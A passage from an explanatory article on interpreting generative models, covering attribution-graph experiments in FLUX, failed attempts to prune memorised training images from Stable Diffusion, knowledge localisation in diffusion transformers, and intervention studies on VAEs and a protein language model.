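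A program repeats the calculation for the most influential sources, then for their sources, up to 1,000 times. This takes about 40 minutes per graph. The program then merges the copies of a feature at different positions and drops weak connections, which typically leaves about 310 nodes for a target in the image stream.

Before the program drops anything, the contributions add up exactly, but this is true by construction and shows only that the arithmetic is right. To test the predicted effects, the researchers removed single features from the original FLUX and measured how much other features changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.69 for a typical image-stream target and 0.56 for a typical text-stream target, where 1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly. A graph is therefore a useful but unreliable guide to how strongly one feature affects another.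 This test is also the most direct evidence for the pathway claims, and it did not require anyone to interpret images.

### Blind labels

To test what happens at the end of the chain, the researchers had annotators compare 4,099 pairs of pictures across ten experiments. For each pair, an annotator saw the prompt, the original picture and an altered picture from the same seed, then answered one question from a list fixed in advance. The annotator did not see which intervention the researchers had used.

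Hiding the intervention from annotators makes it harder for their expectations to influence the labels, though they may still guess it from an obvious change.

Three people labelled every pair in five of the experiments. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 88 percent of pictures and would agree on 50 percent by chance, κ is 0.76. The actual values for pairs of annotators ranged from 0.71 to 0.80, which is good but not complete agreement. The other five experiments, including the main one on colour, had a single annotator. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, then labelled all ten experiments as a further check.

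### Cats that vanish only at early steps

Across 20 target features in the image stream, the text stream supplied 89.9 percent of the influence in the attribution graphs at the first of the four denoising steps and 5.4 percent at the last. If the graphs are right, changing text features should alter the picture only when the change is made in the early steps.

The researchers tested this with text features for "cat". They suppressed each feature by multiplying its activation by −30. A factor of 1 would leave the feature unchanged, and a factor of 0 would ablate it. Transcoder features are never negative in normal use, so this intervention pushes them outside their usual range, and factors this large can damage a picture for reasons unrelated to the claim. Suppressing the features in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 percent of 36 pictures, while suppressing them in the last two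 steps removed it from none.

The contrast rules out the possibility that the intervention damages the picture whenever it is applied. But Tinaz and colleagues had already found that a generator settles the composition early, so perhaps no change to any feature in either stream would remove a cat at a late step. The result does little to distinguish that explanation from the fading influence of the text, because both predict 72 percent early and nothing late. Suppressing cat features in the image stream at the late steps could help to separate them. If the cat disappeared, late changes would still be possible, and the explanation would have to lie in the text stream.

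The same shift from text to image appeared almost unchanged in FLUX.1[dev], a related model that takes 50 steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the shift went only about halfway, and the text stream still supplied 36 percent of the influence at the last step the researchers examined.

### Two ways to lose a baseball bat

The researchers used a graph for the phrase "baseball bat" to find two sets of five text features. Features in the concept set are active on the words "baseball bat" themselves, while those in the context set are active on related words, such as "batter" and "glove". Someone who chose features by their activity on "baseball bat" would have missed the context set.

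Suppressing the context features and suppressing the concept features had different effects, each tested on 48 pictures. With the context features suppressed, 87.5 percent of pictures showed an object that had kept its shape but was no longer recognisable as a bat, typically a plain wooden stick, compared with 27.1 percent with the concept features suppressed. Suppressing the concept features replaced or removed the object in 45.8 percent of pictures, compared with 6.3 percent for the context features. With both sets suppressed, only one picture in 48 still showed a recognisable bat.

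Both interventions changed five features by the same factor, so general damage is a poor explanation for the difference. The result supports the claim that the model uses each set of features. It is more specific than the result of the tree experiment because it distinguishes losing an object from losing what makes it recognisable.

That distinction is also hard to judge, because people can see the same object and disagree about whether it is a baseball bat. The vision-language model labeled the object a clear bat in 53 of the 114 cases where the annotators saw only a stick-like object. By the model's labels, suppressing the context features had the expected effect in 37.5 percent of pictures, compared with 87.5 percent by the annotators' labels, but still more often than suppressing the concept features did.

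The opposite intervention gives some support to the name "baseball context". When the researchers strongly amplified these five features for prompts about an ambiguous "bat", 70 percent of the pictures showed the baseball meaning. But in examples of "a bat flying at night", suppressing the context features at twice the earlier strength removed the animal's wings. Suppressing features that represented only baseball should not do that, so either the name is too narrow or the stronger suppression disturbed something else.

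### A dog that does not turn into a cat

In a graph for a cat feature, one text feature had many negative connections and was most active on the word "dog". The researchers proposed that it holds back cat features when the prompt asks for a dog. They tested this with 36 pictures for each intervention:

| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Suppress the cat features | Cat disappears in 88.9% |
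| Dog | Invert the suppressor alone | A cat appears in none |
| Dog | Suppress the dog features alone | Dog disappears in 29 pictures, and a cat appears in one |
| Dog | Suppress the dog features and invert the suppressor | A cat appears in 36.1% |

The researchers expected no cats from inverting the suppressor alone, because other features still represent the dog. Their correct prediction is weak evidence, because inverting a feature that had nothing to do with cats would also produce no cats. The likelihood ratio is again about 1. Finding no cats in 36 pictures also does not show that this inversion can never produce one. If a cat appeared in 8 percent of such pictures on average, 36 independent pictures would still have about a 5 percent chance of containing none.

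The combined intervention is more informative because it made cats appear in 13 pictures, while suppressing the dog features alone did so in only one. However, the researchers used a factor of −20 on the dog features in the combined test and −60 when they suppressed those features alone. The weaker suppression may have left more of an animal for the generator to turn into a cat. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the suppressor's effect. Two missing controls are suppressing the dog features alone at −20 and inverting an unrelated feature alongside them.

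### Four features to change a colour

The colour experiment has much better controls. FLUX tends to draw stop signs, ladybirds and pomegranates in red even when the prompt asks for another colour. Suppressing one image feature for red corrected the colour in only a minority of the pictures. Suppressing that feature together with three text features from its graph produced the requested colour in 26 to 30 out of 30 pictures, depending on the prompt.

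Four features might simply work better than one, whichever four they are. The researchers therefore compared several ways of choosing the three companions, while keeping the red feature, the number of features and the factor of −80 the same. They chose companions that were

- most active on the words of the prompt,
- much more active on this prompt than on a neutral one,
- often active together with the red feature across 48 other prompts (co-activation), or
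- important in the red feature's attribution graph.

One annotator labelled 240 pictures for each condition, from eight prompts and 30 seeds.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| With companions most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| With companions chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
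| With companions chosen by co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| With companions chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The four sets had very different effects, so changing four features is clearly not enough in itself. But the graph's 5.4-point advantage over co-activation in producing the requested colour is not statistically significant. Someone who saw only a white stop sign could not tell whether the researchers had found the features that make the generator draw it red or had picked features that merely tend to be active when something is red, because we would expect a white sign in either case.

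The side effects distinguish between the accounts a little better. Features that are often active alongside red may also help to draw the object, so suppressing them should destroy it more often. Suppressing them destroyed the object in 21.7 percent of pictures, compared with 13.8 percent for the graph's features. The sign's shape may be better evidence than its colour of what happens inside the network, although the researchers set out to change the colour.

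This difference is fragile, though. The graph's features destroyed the object in all 30 pictures of "a blue strawberry on a white plate". The researchers suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable. The other seven prompts produced only three of the 33 failures (13.8 percent of 240 pictures), so adding or removing a single prompt could change the comparison a good deal. The gap in destroyed objects was also smaller when measured with the vision-language model, at 2.5 points instead of 7.9, and was not significant.

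The graph's advantage is clearer in two other generators. Among FLUX.1[dev] pictures that were red without intervention, the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9 percent, compared with 62.7 percent for co-activation. They destroyed the object in 7.2 percent, compared with 31.3 percent for co-activation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's features also did better on both measures, but they destroyed a third of the objects. The vision-language model was the only judge in these tests.

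The comparison matches the number of features but not the size of the change. Multiplying by −80 changes a strongly active feature far more than a weakly active one, so the co-activation set may have done more damage because its features were more active. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by adding a feature's direction in an amount scaled to the typical size of the activations. They also try several strengths and score the target area separately from the rest of the picture. In one of their examples, doubling the strength of a feature made a dress no closer to "red dress" but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. A fairer test of the graph's features would likewise compare the damage at strengths where both sets produce the requested colour equally often.

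### Reflections, numbers and a missing cat

An experiment on reflections shows the value of checking side effects more clearly. The researchers had found a feature for reflections in block 12, and its strongest source in the graph, by far, was a similar feature in block 11. Suppressing the block 11 feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures, and suppressing the block 12 feature did so in 48. Although these counts are similar, the side effects differed. The water or other reflecting surface stayed intact in 38 of the 44 pictures for the block 11 feature, but in only 18 of the 48 for the block 12 feature. Suppressing two other features in block 11, which had little influence in the graph, changed none of the 85 pictures.

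This experiment had one annotator, and the vision-language model applied a stricter standard than the annotator did for what counted as removing a reflection. By that standard, the earlier feature removed the reflection in only 16 pictures, though the model's labels also showed the surface surviving more often.

Pictures can also show that a feature's name is more precise than its effect. For prompts that asked for five objects, the generator drew 5.31 on average. Amplifying the features for "five" should have brought the average closer to five, but it raised it to 6.44. Amplifying "three" gave 4.33, "four" gave 5.49 and "seven" gave 8.05. Features for larger numbers produced more objects, but not the exact number named. The claim that these features stand for exact numbers was easy to test and reject because anyone can count the objects in a picture.

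The prompt "a room without a cat" usually produces a room with a cat. A feature in the text stream is active on both "empty" and "without", so the generator seems to represent the negation. Amplifying the features for emptiness raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75 to 12.5 percent, while suppressing the cat features removed the cat from all 80 pictures. The evidence that the emptiness features represent emptiness comes from the words that activate them, and the pictures give little reason to think that the generator uses these features to leave out a cat.

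### How much of the generator the graphs explain

To find their examples, Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked, and they reported failures. But they chose only features that looked interpretable, so the results are weak evidence about a typical feature, just as the work on curve detectors was weak evidence about a random unit in InceptionV1.

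Even for the chosen features, the graphs are incomplete. For a target in the image stream, other features account on average for 46 percent of the value the graph is meant to explain. Another 30 percent comes from errors, either because the transcoders predict the MLPs imperfectly or because the program stops before tracing every source. The original text and noise contribute 12 percent directly, and the rest is lost when the program drops small contributions. For targets in the text stream, features account for 84 percent.

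The graphs also take the attention weights as given. They can show that information from "stop sign" reaches a patch of the picture, but not why that patch attends to those words. The graphs cover only the first 16 blocks, and the other 41 may change the result before it becomes a picture.

In the graph, the three companion features make the red feature more active, but they probably also act by other routes, perhaps through other features for red. Multiplying the red feature by −80 already stops it from adding any red to the picture. If the companions worked only through that feature, suppressing them as well should have had no further effect, yet it raised the share of pictures with the requested colour from 56.2 to 82.1 percent.

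To test the route in the graph, a researcher could suppress only the three companions while holding the red feature at its original value. If the sign stayed red, that would suggest the companions normally work through the red feature. If it turned white, they must have another route strong enough to change the color on its own. In the published comparison, the researchers changed the red feature and its companions together, so the sign could have turned white whether or not the companions had another route.

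## Memorised images that seemed to have been removed

Trees disappear when a researcher removes the tree units, but an ablation like this can't establish that the generator kept its knowledge of trees in those units. The kitchen generator, for example, also drew windows while its window unit was inactive. Two studies from 2024 claimed to have found where early versions of Stable Diffusion stored the training images they sometimes copied. Such copies are unusually easy to recognise. Each study removed a small part of the network, and the copies stopped appearing. In 2026, another study recovered most of the images from networks pruned in the same two ways.

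### Prompts that return a training image

Stable Diffusion v1.4 learned from captioned images from the web. For most prompts, it draws a different picture each time the random starting noise changes. For a few, it returns almost exactly the same training image whatever the noise, usually because the training data contained many duplicates of that image. The image may be private or under copyright, so developers would like to remove it from the model without retraining from scratch.

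Much of the research on this problem uses a public list of 500 such prompts. The model copies the whole image for 112 of them and only part of one for the other 388, such as the shape of a phone case whose pattern varies. Newer models copy less because their developers removed duplicates from the training data, so v1.4 remains a standard test case. *JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) and *TACO* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) both use v1.4 to "localise" memorisation, that is, to find the pixels that the model copied. The 2024 claims, however, are about which parts of the network hold the copy.

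Researchers detect copies with a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. Two identical images have a similarity score of 1, and a score above 0.7 counts as a copy.

### Four neurons, or one percent of the weights

A text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, which is a list of vectors, one for each token position. The image network receives this embedding only through its cross-attention layers, where each part of the picture takes in information from the prompt. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for memorisation in the neurons that compute this information. Their method, NeMo, takes each neuron's activation on a memorised prompt, a, and compares it with the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on ordinary prompts:

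z = (a − μ) / σ

NeMo first switches off neurons whose scores are more than five standard deviations from the mean, then lowers this threshold until the copying stops. It tests each of the switched-off neurons by switching it back on, and keeps off only those whose return brings back the copy.

For prompts that returned a whole image, the median number of neurons left in the set was four, and 28 prompts had only one. Switching these neurons off lowered the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, and the pictures still matched their prompts about as well as before. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered the similarity only to 0.80. This well-controlled ablation strongly supports a use claim, that the network relies on these neurons to produce the copy when it receives this prompt.

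The paper's summary goes further and describes single neurons as "responsible for memorizing particular training samples". The paper is more careful when it explains the method, where it describes the neurons as triggering the copying while other parts of the network carry it out. The small number of neurons doesn't show which description is right, because NeMo looks for a small set that is enough to stop the copying, and disabling one necessary part would do that however many others are involved. One of the neurons was also involved in copying several different podcast covers, which makes more sense if it helps to start the copying than if it contains the covers.

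Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, studied Stable Diffusion v1.5 and searched a different part of the network, the feed-forward layers that process each position of the picture separately. They adapted Wanda, a method for pruning language models, which means setting some of their weights to zero. It scores each weight by

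importance = |weight| × overall size of the input that the weight multiplies

They pruned weights whose scores on memorised prompts were in the top 1 percent and higher than their scores on an empty prompt. Ten different groups of ten memorised prompts gave very similar sets of weights, and pruning the weights found with one group also reduced copying for prompts outside it. They concluded that memorisation is located in a single small region of the network.

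The groups may also overlap because the method used an empty prompt as its comparison, and so partly selected weights that matter for any prompt with words in it. Ordinary prompts that do not return copies would have been a better comparison.

### The copies come back

Both studies used memorised prompts to choose what to prune, and judged success by whether prompts still returned copies. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), whose team included all five researchers behind NeMo, tested whether the pruned networks could still produce the images from other inputs. The team left the pruned weights unchanged and gave the networks altered text embeddings, which need not correspond to any words a person could type.

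They counted an image as memorised if at least one of ten generations, each from different noise, had a similarity above 0.7. These are the results for the 112 prompts that return whole images, with images that the model had not memorised as a control:

| Images and network | Original prompt | Altered embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, before pruning | 98% | |
| Memorised, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
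| Memorised, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Not memorised, no pruning | 0% | 0% |

NeMo left a fifth of the images recoverable even with the original prompts. Hintersdorf and colleagues had reported a median similarity, which can be low even if some prompts still produce copies.

The last row of the table is a necessary control, because an altered embedding might itself supply the picture. An embedding contains 59,136 numbers, while the model's internal version of a picture contains only 16,384, so an embedding has plenty of room to specify an image that the model never memorised. This rarely happened with the amount of effort the researchers allowed. The table gives a rate of zero, and a fuller set of results gives 2 percent. But the control depends on that limit. With three times the effort, the rate for images that the model had not memorised rose to 25 percent, and with 20 times the effort,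 the researchers could make the model reproduce all 100 ordinary photographs they tried.

Memorised images were therefore much easier to recover than images the model had never memorised. If pruning had erased an image, an altered embedding should produce it about 2 percent of the time, the rate for images that were never memorised. After Wanda, the figure was 72 percent, a likelihood ratio of 36 in favour of the image still being in the model in some form. The model's general ability to draw similar things cannot easily explain this result, because pictures it had itself generated from ordinary prompts took up to four times the allowed effort to reproduce.

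Kowalczuk and colleagues found the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 2.0, though with only 32 images. Altered embeddings raised the rate from 6 to 100 percent after NeMo and from 0 to 53 percent after Wanda.

### Three further checks on location

The team then tested more directly whether each memorised image is stored in a particular place in the network. They took one image and found 100 embeddings that made the model copy it. These were even further apart than 100 random embeddings. The model can therefore produce the same image from very different inputs, and blocking the original prompt blocks only one of them. This doesn't yet show that the image is spread through the network, because all 100 embeddings could act through the same few weights.

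Next, they recorded the activations that these embeddings caused in the layers where NeMo and Wanda operate. The activations differed about as much as those for 100 prompts that return 100 different images. For NeMo's layers, this adds little to the previous result. An activation there is just the embedding multiplied by fixed weights, so different embeddings will usually give different activations. The rest of the network is more informative. Activations there also varied a great deal for the same image, but in layers that work directly on the picture, especially the deeper ones, they varied less than for different images. Some of the later processing may therefore be shared, as one would expect when the network is producing the same picture.

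Finally, Kowalczuk and colleagues checked whether each pruning method would choose the same weights for an image regardless of which embedding triggered it. They measured agreement as the intersection over union of the weights chosen for two embeddings. For Wanda, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 elsewhere, but the high values are misleading because NeMo often chose no weights in the later layers, and the researchers counted two empty sets as perfect agreement. With both methods, the weights chosen for two embeddings of the same image overlapped about as much as those chosen for prompts for different images, so the chosen weights are weak evidence of where any particular image is stored.

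The two methods also gave different results. NeMo found neurons to prune in only four of the seven layers it searched, mostly in the first, while Wanda found weights in every layer it searched. This is weaker evidence against memorisation having a specific location than it may seem, because the methods search different kinds of layer and could never have chosen the same weights. Each could have found a different necessary step in the same process.

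Running NeMo repeatedly provides a stronger test. After each round of pruning, the researchers found new altered embeddings, used them to identify more neurons and pruned those too. After five rounds, new embeddings still recovered 99 percent of the images. In some cases, NeMo found no more neurons to prune, even though an embedding still produced the copy.

### One route and every route

After pruning with Wanda, none of the 1,120 pictures generated from the original prompts was a copy. If we treat the pictures as independent, the average copying rate for these prompts is unlikely to have been above 0.3 percent. More pictures from the same prompts could lower that limit, but they wouldn't show whether other embeddings still produce copies.

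To claim that an image is no longer in the network, one has to show that no input can produce it. Similarly, if only a few neurons hold the image, removing them should stop the network from copying it, whatever the input. A single embedding that still produces the image refutes either claim, and Kowalczuk and colleagues found one for nearly all of the 112 images after applying NeMo.

Hintersdorf and colleagues' own comparisons already showed that a missing copy proves little. Adding four random tokens to a memorised prompt lowered the median similarity to 0.09, exactly as pruning did, but the tokens can't have deleted the image because they changed none of the network's weights. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) likewise traces part of the copying to near-identical vectors that fill the unused positions in a prompt, and Gu and colleagues suppress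 copies during generation without changing any weights. The image's absence from pictures made with the original prompt is about equally likely whether the image has gone from the network or something has merely blocked the prompt, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Altered embeddings can disprove a claim that an image is absent from a model, even if they are unrealistic, because that claim covers unusual inputs too. Unusual inputs are poor evidence of how a network normally works, as when optimised images misled researchers about classifiers. The copies also returned when the researchers kept the embeddings no larger overall than those of real prompts. However, an attempt to recover the images with altered text prompts failed. Pruning may therefore be adequate for a service that accepts only text, but it is not adequate for a model that anyone can download, because its users can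 supply any embedding they like.

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is distributed throughout the model. This is harder to establish than the failure of NeMo and Wanda to remove it, because there might still be a small set of weights, outside the layers those methods search, that the model uses to reproduce a memorised image however the image is triggered. To find such a set, researchers would have to look for weights whose removal stops the copying for many different embeddings at once and leaves other pictures intact. The closest Kowalczuk and colleagues came to this was pruning 10 percent of the weights with Wanda instead of 1 percent. Altered embeddings then recovered only 1 percent of the memorised images, but the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) rose from about 17 to 37. Pictures from paraphrases of the memorised prompts were also much worse, so the pruning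 had damaged the model's ordinary knowledge.

The researchers had more success when they retrained all the weights so that embeddings that had triggered a copy produced similar but different pictures. This reduced recovery to 2 percent with little loss of quality. However, because the method changes every weight, it can't show which ones had held the image. The result, like the control, also depends on how much effort goes into altering the embeddings. When the researchers allowed twice as much effort, altered embeddings recovered 29 percent of the memorised images in one test, compared with 8 percent of images that the model had never memorised. The tests were not identical, but the gap suggests that some traces of the memorised images remained after retraining.

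### Withholding a name from some of the blocks

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about broader knowledge, such as what Batman looks like or how Van Gogh painted. They studied three newer generators, including FLUX and PixArt-α, and ranked each network's blocks by how strongly the relevant prompt words affected the picture at that block.

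To test the ranking, they gave most of the network a prompt such as "the Batman walking through a desert", but gave the top-ranked blocks the text information from "a character walking through a desert". If Batman disappeared from the image, the generator must have depended on his name in those blocks. This disrupts the network less than setting activations to zero, because each block still receives information from a normal prompt, though the combination of prompts is unusual.

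In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, replacing the text in four was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80 percent of the artists. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about 12. In FLUX, the test had a larger effect on copyrighted characters, famous places and celebrities than on animals. These differences are evidence about how widely the generators use the words for each kind of thing.

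The test doesn't show that the blocks contain the knowledge. It only withholds Batman's name from some parts of the network that use it, and it changes none of the weights, so whatever the generator learned about him is still there. A block might use the name to retrieve details stored elsewhere in the network. An experimenter could investigate this by giving the same blocks a description without the name, such as "a man in a black cape and a mask with pointed ears". If Batman reappeared, the blocks would not have needed the name to produce him.

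The ranking also does not reliably find the most important blocks. Zarei and colleagues compared it with trying every run of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The six blocks they chose with the ranking lowered a measure of artistic style by 0.070, while the best run lowered it by 0.081. They consider the two results comparable, and their method is about 28 times faster. But the larger effect of another set of six blocks matters for a claim about location.

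Zarei and colleagues also used the ranking to try to remove artists' styles from PixArt-α by retraining only five blocks, which worked about as well as retraining the whole network. But they tested the result with ordinary prompts, as the 2024 studies did, so the test doesn't show whether the styles are gone or the artists' names just no longer produce them. They acknowledge that there is no known correct location to check their results against, and suggest building artificial test cases in which researchers know where the knowledge is.

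### Recognising a copy

Altered embeddings could show that pruning had failed because a near-exact copy of a training photograph is very unlikely to arise by chance, and anyone can compare the two pictures side by side. The pruning's apparent success and the evidence against it both came from pictures that people could inspect.

The same experiment would be much less convincing with a classifier. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe earlier work on classifiers in which researchers switched off units until the label of a memorised training photograph changed. If someone then altered the photograph and the original label, "dog", came back, this would hardly show that the classifier still had that photograph memorised, since it gives the same label to thousands of other dog pictures.

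Copies of only part of an image are harder to recognise, even in a generator. The list included 388 prompts for which the model copies part of an image, but when the researchers compared whole images before any pruning, they counted only 7 percent of these cases as copies. Comparing only the foreground raised the figure to 14 percent. By that measure, altered embeddings produced copies in 35 percent of cases after NeMo and 24 percent after Wanda, compared with 7 percent for images that the model had not memorised. Pruning had again left much of the copied material recoverable, but comparing only whole images would have missed some of it.

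## Outputs that cannot be judged by eye: tables and proteins

Anyone can recognise a copied photograph, but many generators produce outputs that people can't judge by eye. A row of bank records or a string of amino acids is detailed, as a picture is, but it means little to most viewers, so researchers have to rely on a formula or another program to judge it.

### One score for tables and pictures

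A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that summarises each example in a few numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder that rebuilds the example from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises deviation of the latent variables from a standard normal distribution, so the decoder can later turn random draws from that distribution into new examples.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, trained five kinds of VAE on four tables, including census records and measurements of wine, and on dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes on black backgrounds. With three runs of each, they had 75 models, all with ten latent variables. They then swept one latent variable at a time through 51 values and calculated its causal effect strength:

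CES(d) = average of |output with variable d moved − output with variable d at its usual value|

The average covers all examples, positions in the sweep, and columns or pixels. Nobody has to recognise anything in the output, so the formula works for tables as well as pictures.

One of the five kinds, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty on the latent variables, here by four. Its average score was 0.133 on the pictures but 0.043 on the tables. On the census records it scored 0.0003, about 260 times lower than the standard VAE's 0.078, so changing a latent variable had almost no effect on the row.

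Roy and colleagues attribute this to poor reconstruction. The heavier penalty leaves the latent variables with too little information to rebuild a row. The decoder learns to make little use of them, so it barely responds when they change. The β-VAE's reconstruction error was 2.0 to 2.7 times the standard VAE's on the tables, but only 1.06 times on the pictures. Across all 75 models, those with higher reconstruction error tended to have weaker causal effects (correlation −0.886).

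The explanation is plausible, but the comparison between tables and pictures is shaky. The researchers tried only one value of β and one collection of pictures. The score also depends on units. A pixel is 0 or 1, while they rescaled the tables' continuous columns to have a standard deviation of 1, so equal scores don't necessarily mean equally important effects.

The errors for the pictures are also puzzling. They range from 0.245 to 0.271, which Roy and colleagues describe as very low. But if every pixel is 0 or 1, a uniformly grey picture has an error of 0.25, and a black one has a lower error because the shapes are small. Either the researchers measured the error on some other scale or their models barely reproduced the shapes. One reconstructed picture would show which, but the paper contains only charts and tables of scores.

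### Modularity, which the output does not reveal

The researchers also measured modularity, which is high when each latent variable responds to only one group of related columns, such as those about education:

M = 1 − (average entropy of a latent variable's responses across the groups) / log G

G is the number of groups. A variable that responds to only one group scores 1, and one that responds equally to all of them scores 0. A variable whose responses to four groups were 45, 25, 15 and 15 percent of the total would score 0.08.

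Averaged over all five kinds of model, modularity was 0.092 on tables and 0.125 on pictures, or 26 percent lower on tables. The paper's summary gives the difference as about 50 percent, which is roughly true of the standard VAE, but the β-VAE scored higher on tables. All of these values are close to zero. When the researchers assigned columns and pixels to groups at random, the average over all the models fell only from 0.099 to 0.080, so most of the score depends little on whether the groups are meaningful.

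Someone who could read a table as easily as a picture still couldn't see modularity in it. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, point out that generators with completely different internal mechanisms can produce the same distribution of outputs. In their simplest case, the output is a weighted sum of normally distributed latent variables plus noise:

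x = Bz + ε = (BP)(Pᵀz) + ε

P is any rotation. The rotated variables Pᵀz have the same distribution as z, so the two models generate the same kinds of row equally often. Suppose one latent variable controls a wine's acidity and another controls its sulphur. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two variables that each affect both properties equally, and modularity drops from 1 to 0 without any change in the wines the model generates. To distinguish the two models, a researcher has to change a latent variable and see what changes in the output.

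### Sweeping a variable too far

Roy and colleagues sweep each latent variable over three of its own standard deviations in either direction. An earlier version of the method moved every variable from −3 to 3, regardless of how much it normally varied.

To see why this matters, suppose that a variable has a standard deviation σ of 0.1 and that the decoder is locally linear, with each unit of the variable changing the output by 2. Over a sweep from −3 to 3, the average distance from the centre is 1.5, so the score is 3. Over the variable's own range, from −0.3 to 0.3, the average distance is 0.15 and the score is 0.3. In general, the fixed sweep overstates the variable's influence by a factor of 1/σ, which here is ten. Its ends are 30 standard deviations from the centre. (The paper prints 300, apparently because it divides by the variance, 0.01.)

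An error as large as this is probably rare. A latent variable's variance has two parts, one from differences between examples and one from the encoder's uncertainty about each example. Roy and colleagues take σ to be the square root of the larger part. Training pulls the total variance towards 1. If the total reaches 1, the larger part is at least 0.5, so σ is at least about 0.71 and the fixed sweep overstates influence by a factor of about 1.4 at most. The formula is also least reliable in the extreme cases, since few decoders remain linear over 30 standard deviations.

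A sweep this wide is an out-of-range intervention, like forcing door units on in the middle of the sky, as Bau and colleagues did. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2018) notes that assigning a large value to a neuron can saturate the neurons after it and produce artefacts. A viewer would probably notice these in a picture of a face, but in a table the result might be a 23-year-old who has spent 31 years in the same job, and each number looks normal until someone compares the two columns.

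Pictures therefore give some warning that tables don't, but the warning is unreliable. The sky looked normal when the door units were on, and when Mazur and colleagues multiplied features by −80, most of the objects in their pictures remained. However, a program can check every row of a table against simple rules about age and employment, while nobody can write an equally simple rule for what makes a face possible.

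### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Another way to avoid extreme values is to use values from a different run of the network. Besserve and colleagues generated two pictures, recorded the values of a group of channels while the network made the second, and put those values into the run that made the first. The later layers then produced a hybrid of the two pictures. In face generators, this could transfer one person's hair to another. In a generator trained on ImageNet, mixing a koala with a teddy bear could produce a teddy bear in a tree.

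Although the borrowed values are natural, their combination with the rest of the layer may be unnatural. Besserve and colleagues show that the swap is safe if the group and the other channels share no latent variables. In most generators they share many, because every channel depends on the same random numbers.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show geometrically how swapping values between inputs can produce unnatural combinations. Suppose the natural values of two units fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin, with one input at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is √2 r from the origin and so outside the circle. They prove that enough swaps will produce values outside any natural region that isn't a box aligned with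 the units. They also tested three common methods on real networks, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Moving an activation outside its natural range is harmless if the later layers don't respond to the direction of the move, because the output can't change. But the move can also activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They build a small network that chooses label A when the sum of three units is above zero. For natural examples of A, either the first or the second unit is active. An experimenter takes the average difference between the activations for A and B and adds it to the activations for B. The label changes to A, as she predicted. In one of the two cases, however, it changes only because the third unit has become active, which never happens in normal use.

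The same thing could happen in an image generator. If steering made a tree appear through a hidden pathway, the tree could look perfect, and the viewer would have no reason to suspect that the generator normally draws trees another way. A use claim or pathway claim based on the picture would then be wrong. To detect the error, the researcher would have to compare the later activations with those from natural pictures of trees.

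Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training their intervention method with an added term that penalises altered activations for moving away from the average of natural activations that should have the same meaning. In a language model with seven billion weights, this brought the activations closer to their natural distribution without making the interventions less accurate. They caution that a smaller departure from that distribution can still activate a hidden pathway, and they recommend testing interventions in many contexts.

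### Four features in a protein model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 common kinds, and its function usually depends on how the chain folds. A protein language model such as ESM-2 learns by filling in missing amino acids in natural sequences. It can also generate new sequences if researchers repeatedly hide some positions and have the model fill them in. Even a biologist usually can't tell how a new sequence will fold by reading it.

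Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, tried to steer a small version of ESM-2 towards four structures. For each structure, they chose the sparse autoencoder feature that best matched database annotations and clamped it, or held its activation at a fixed value. They used values up to 5 or 8, where 1 is the highest these features reach on natural proteins. They started from random sequences of 25 to 40 amino acids and generated 100 sequences at each setting.

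They also tested a remedy for out-of-range activations. They trained a diffusion model on natural activations from ESM-2, then used it to add noise to each clamped activation and remove it again, which should return the activation to its natural range. The table gives the results without and with this correction, separated by a slash:

| Feature and measurement | No clamp | Clamp of 1 | Clamp of 5 |
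|---|---|---|---|
| Helix: share of the chain in a helix | 54% / 77% | 73% / 78% | 72% / 75% |
| Beta strand: share of the chain in a strand | 0.1% / 0.2% | 2.9% / 1.8% | 11.0% / 6.0% |
| Coiled coil: sequences that a program accepts | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 6% / 33% |
| Zinc finger: sequences with any partial match | 65% / 67% | 82% / 91% | 82% / 93% |

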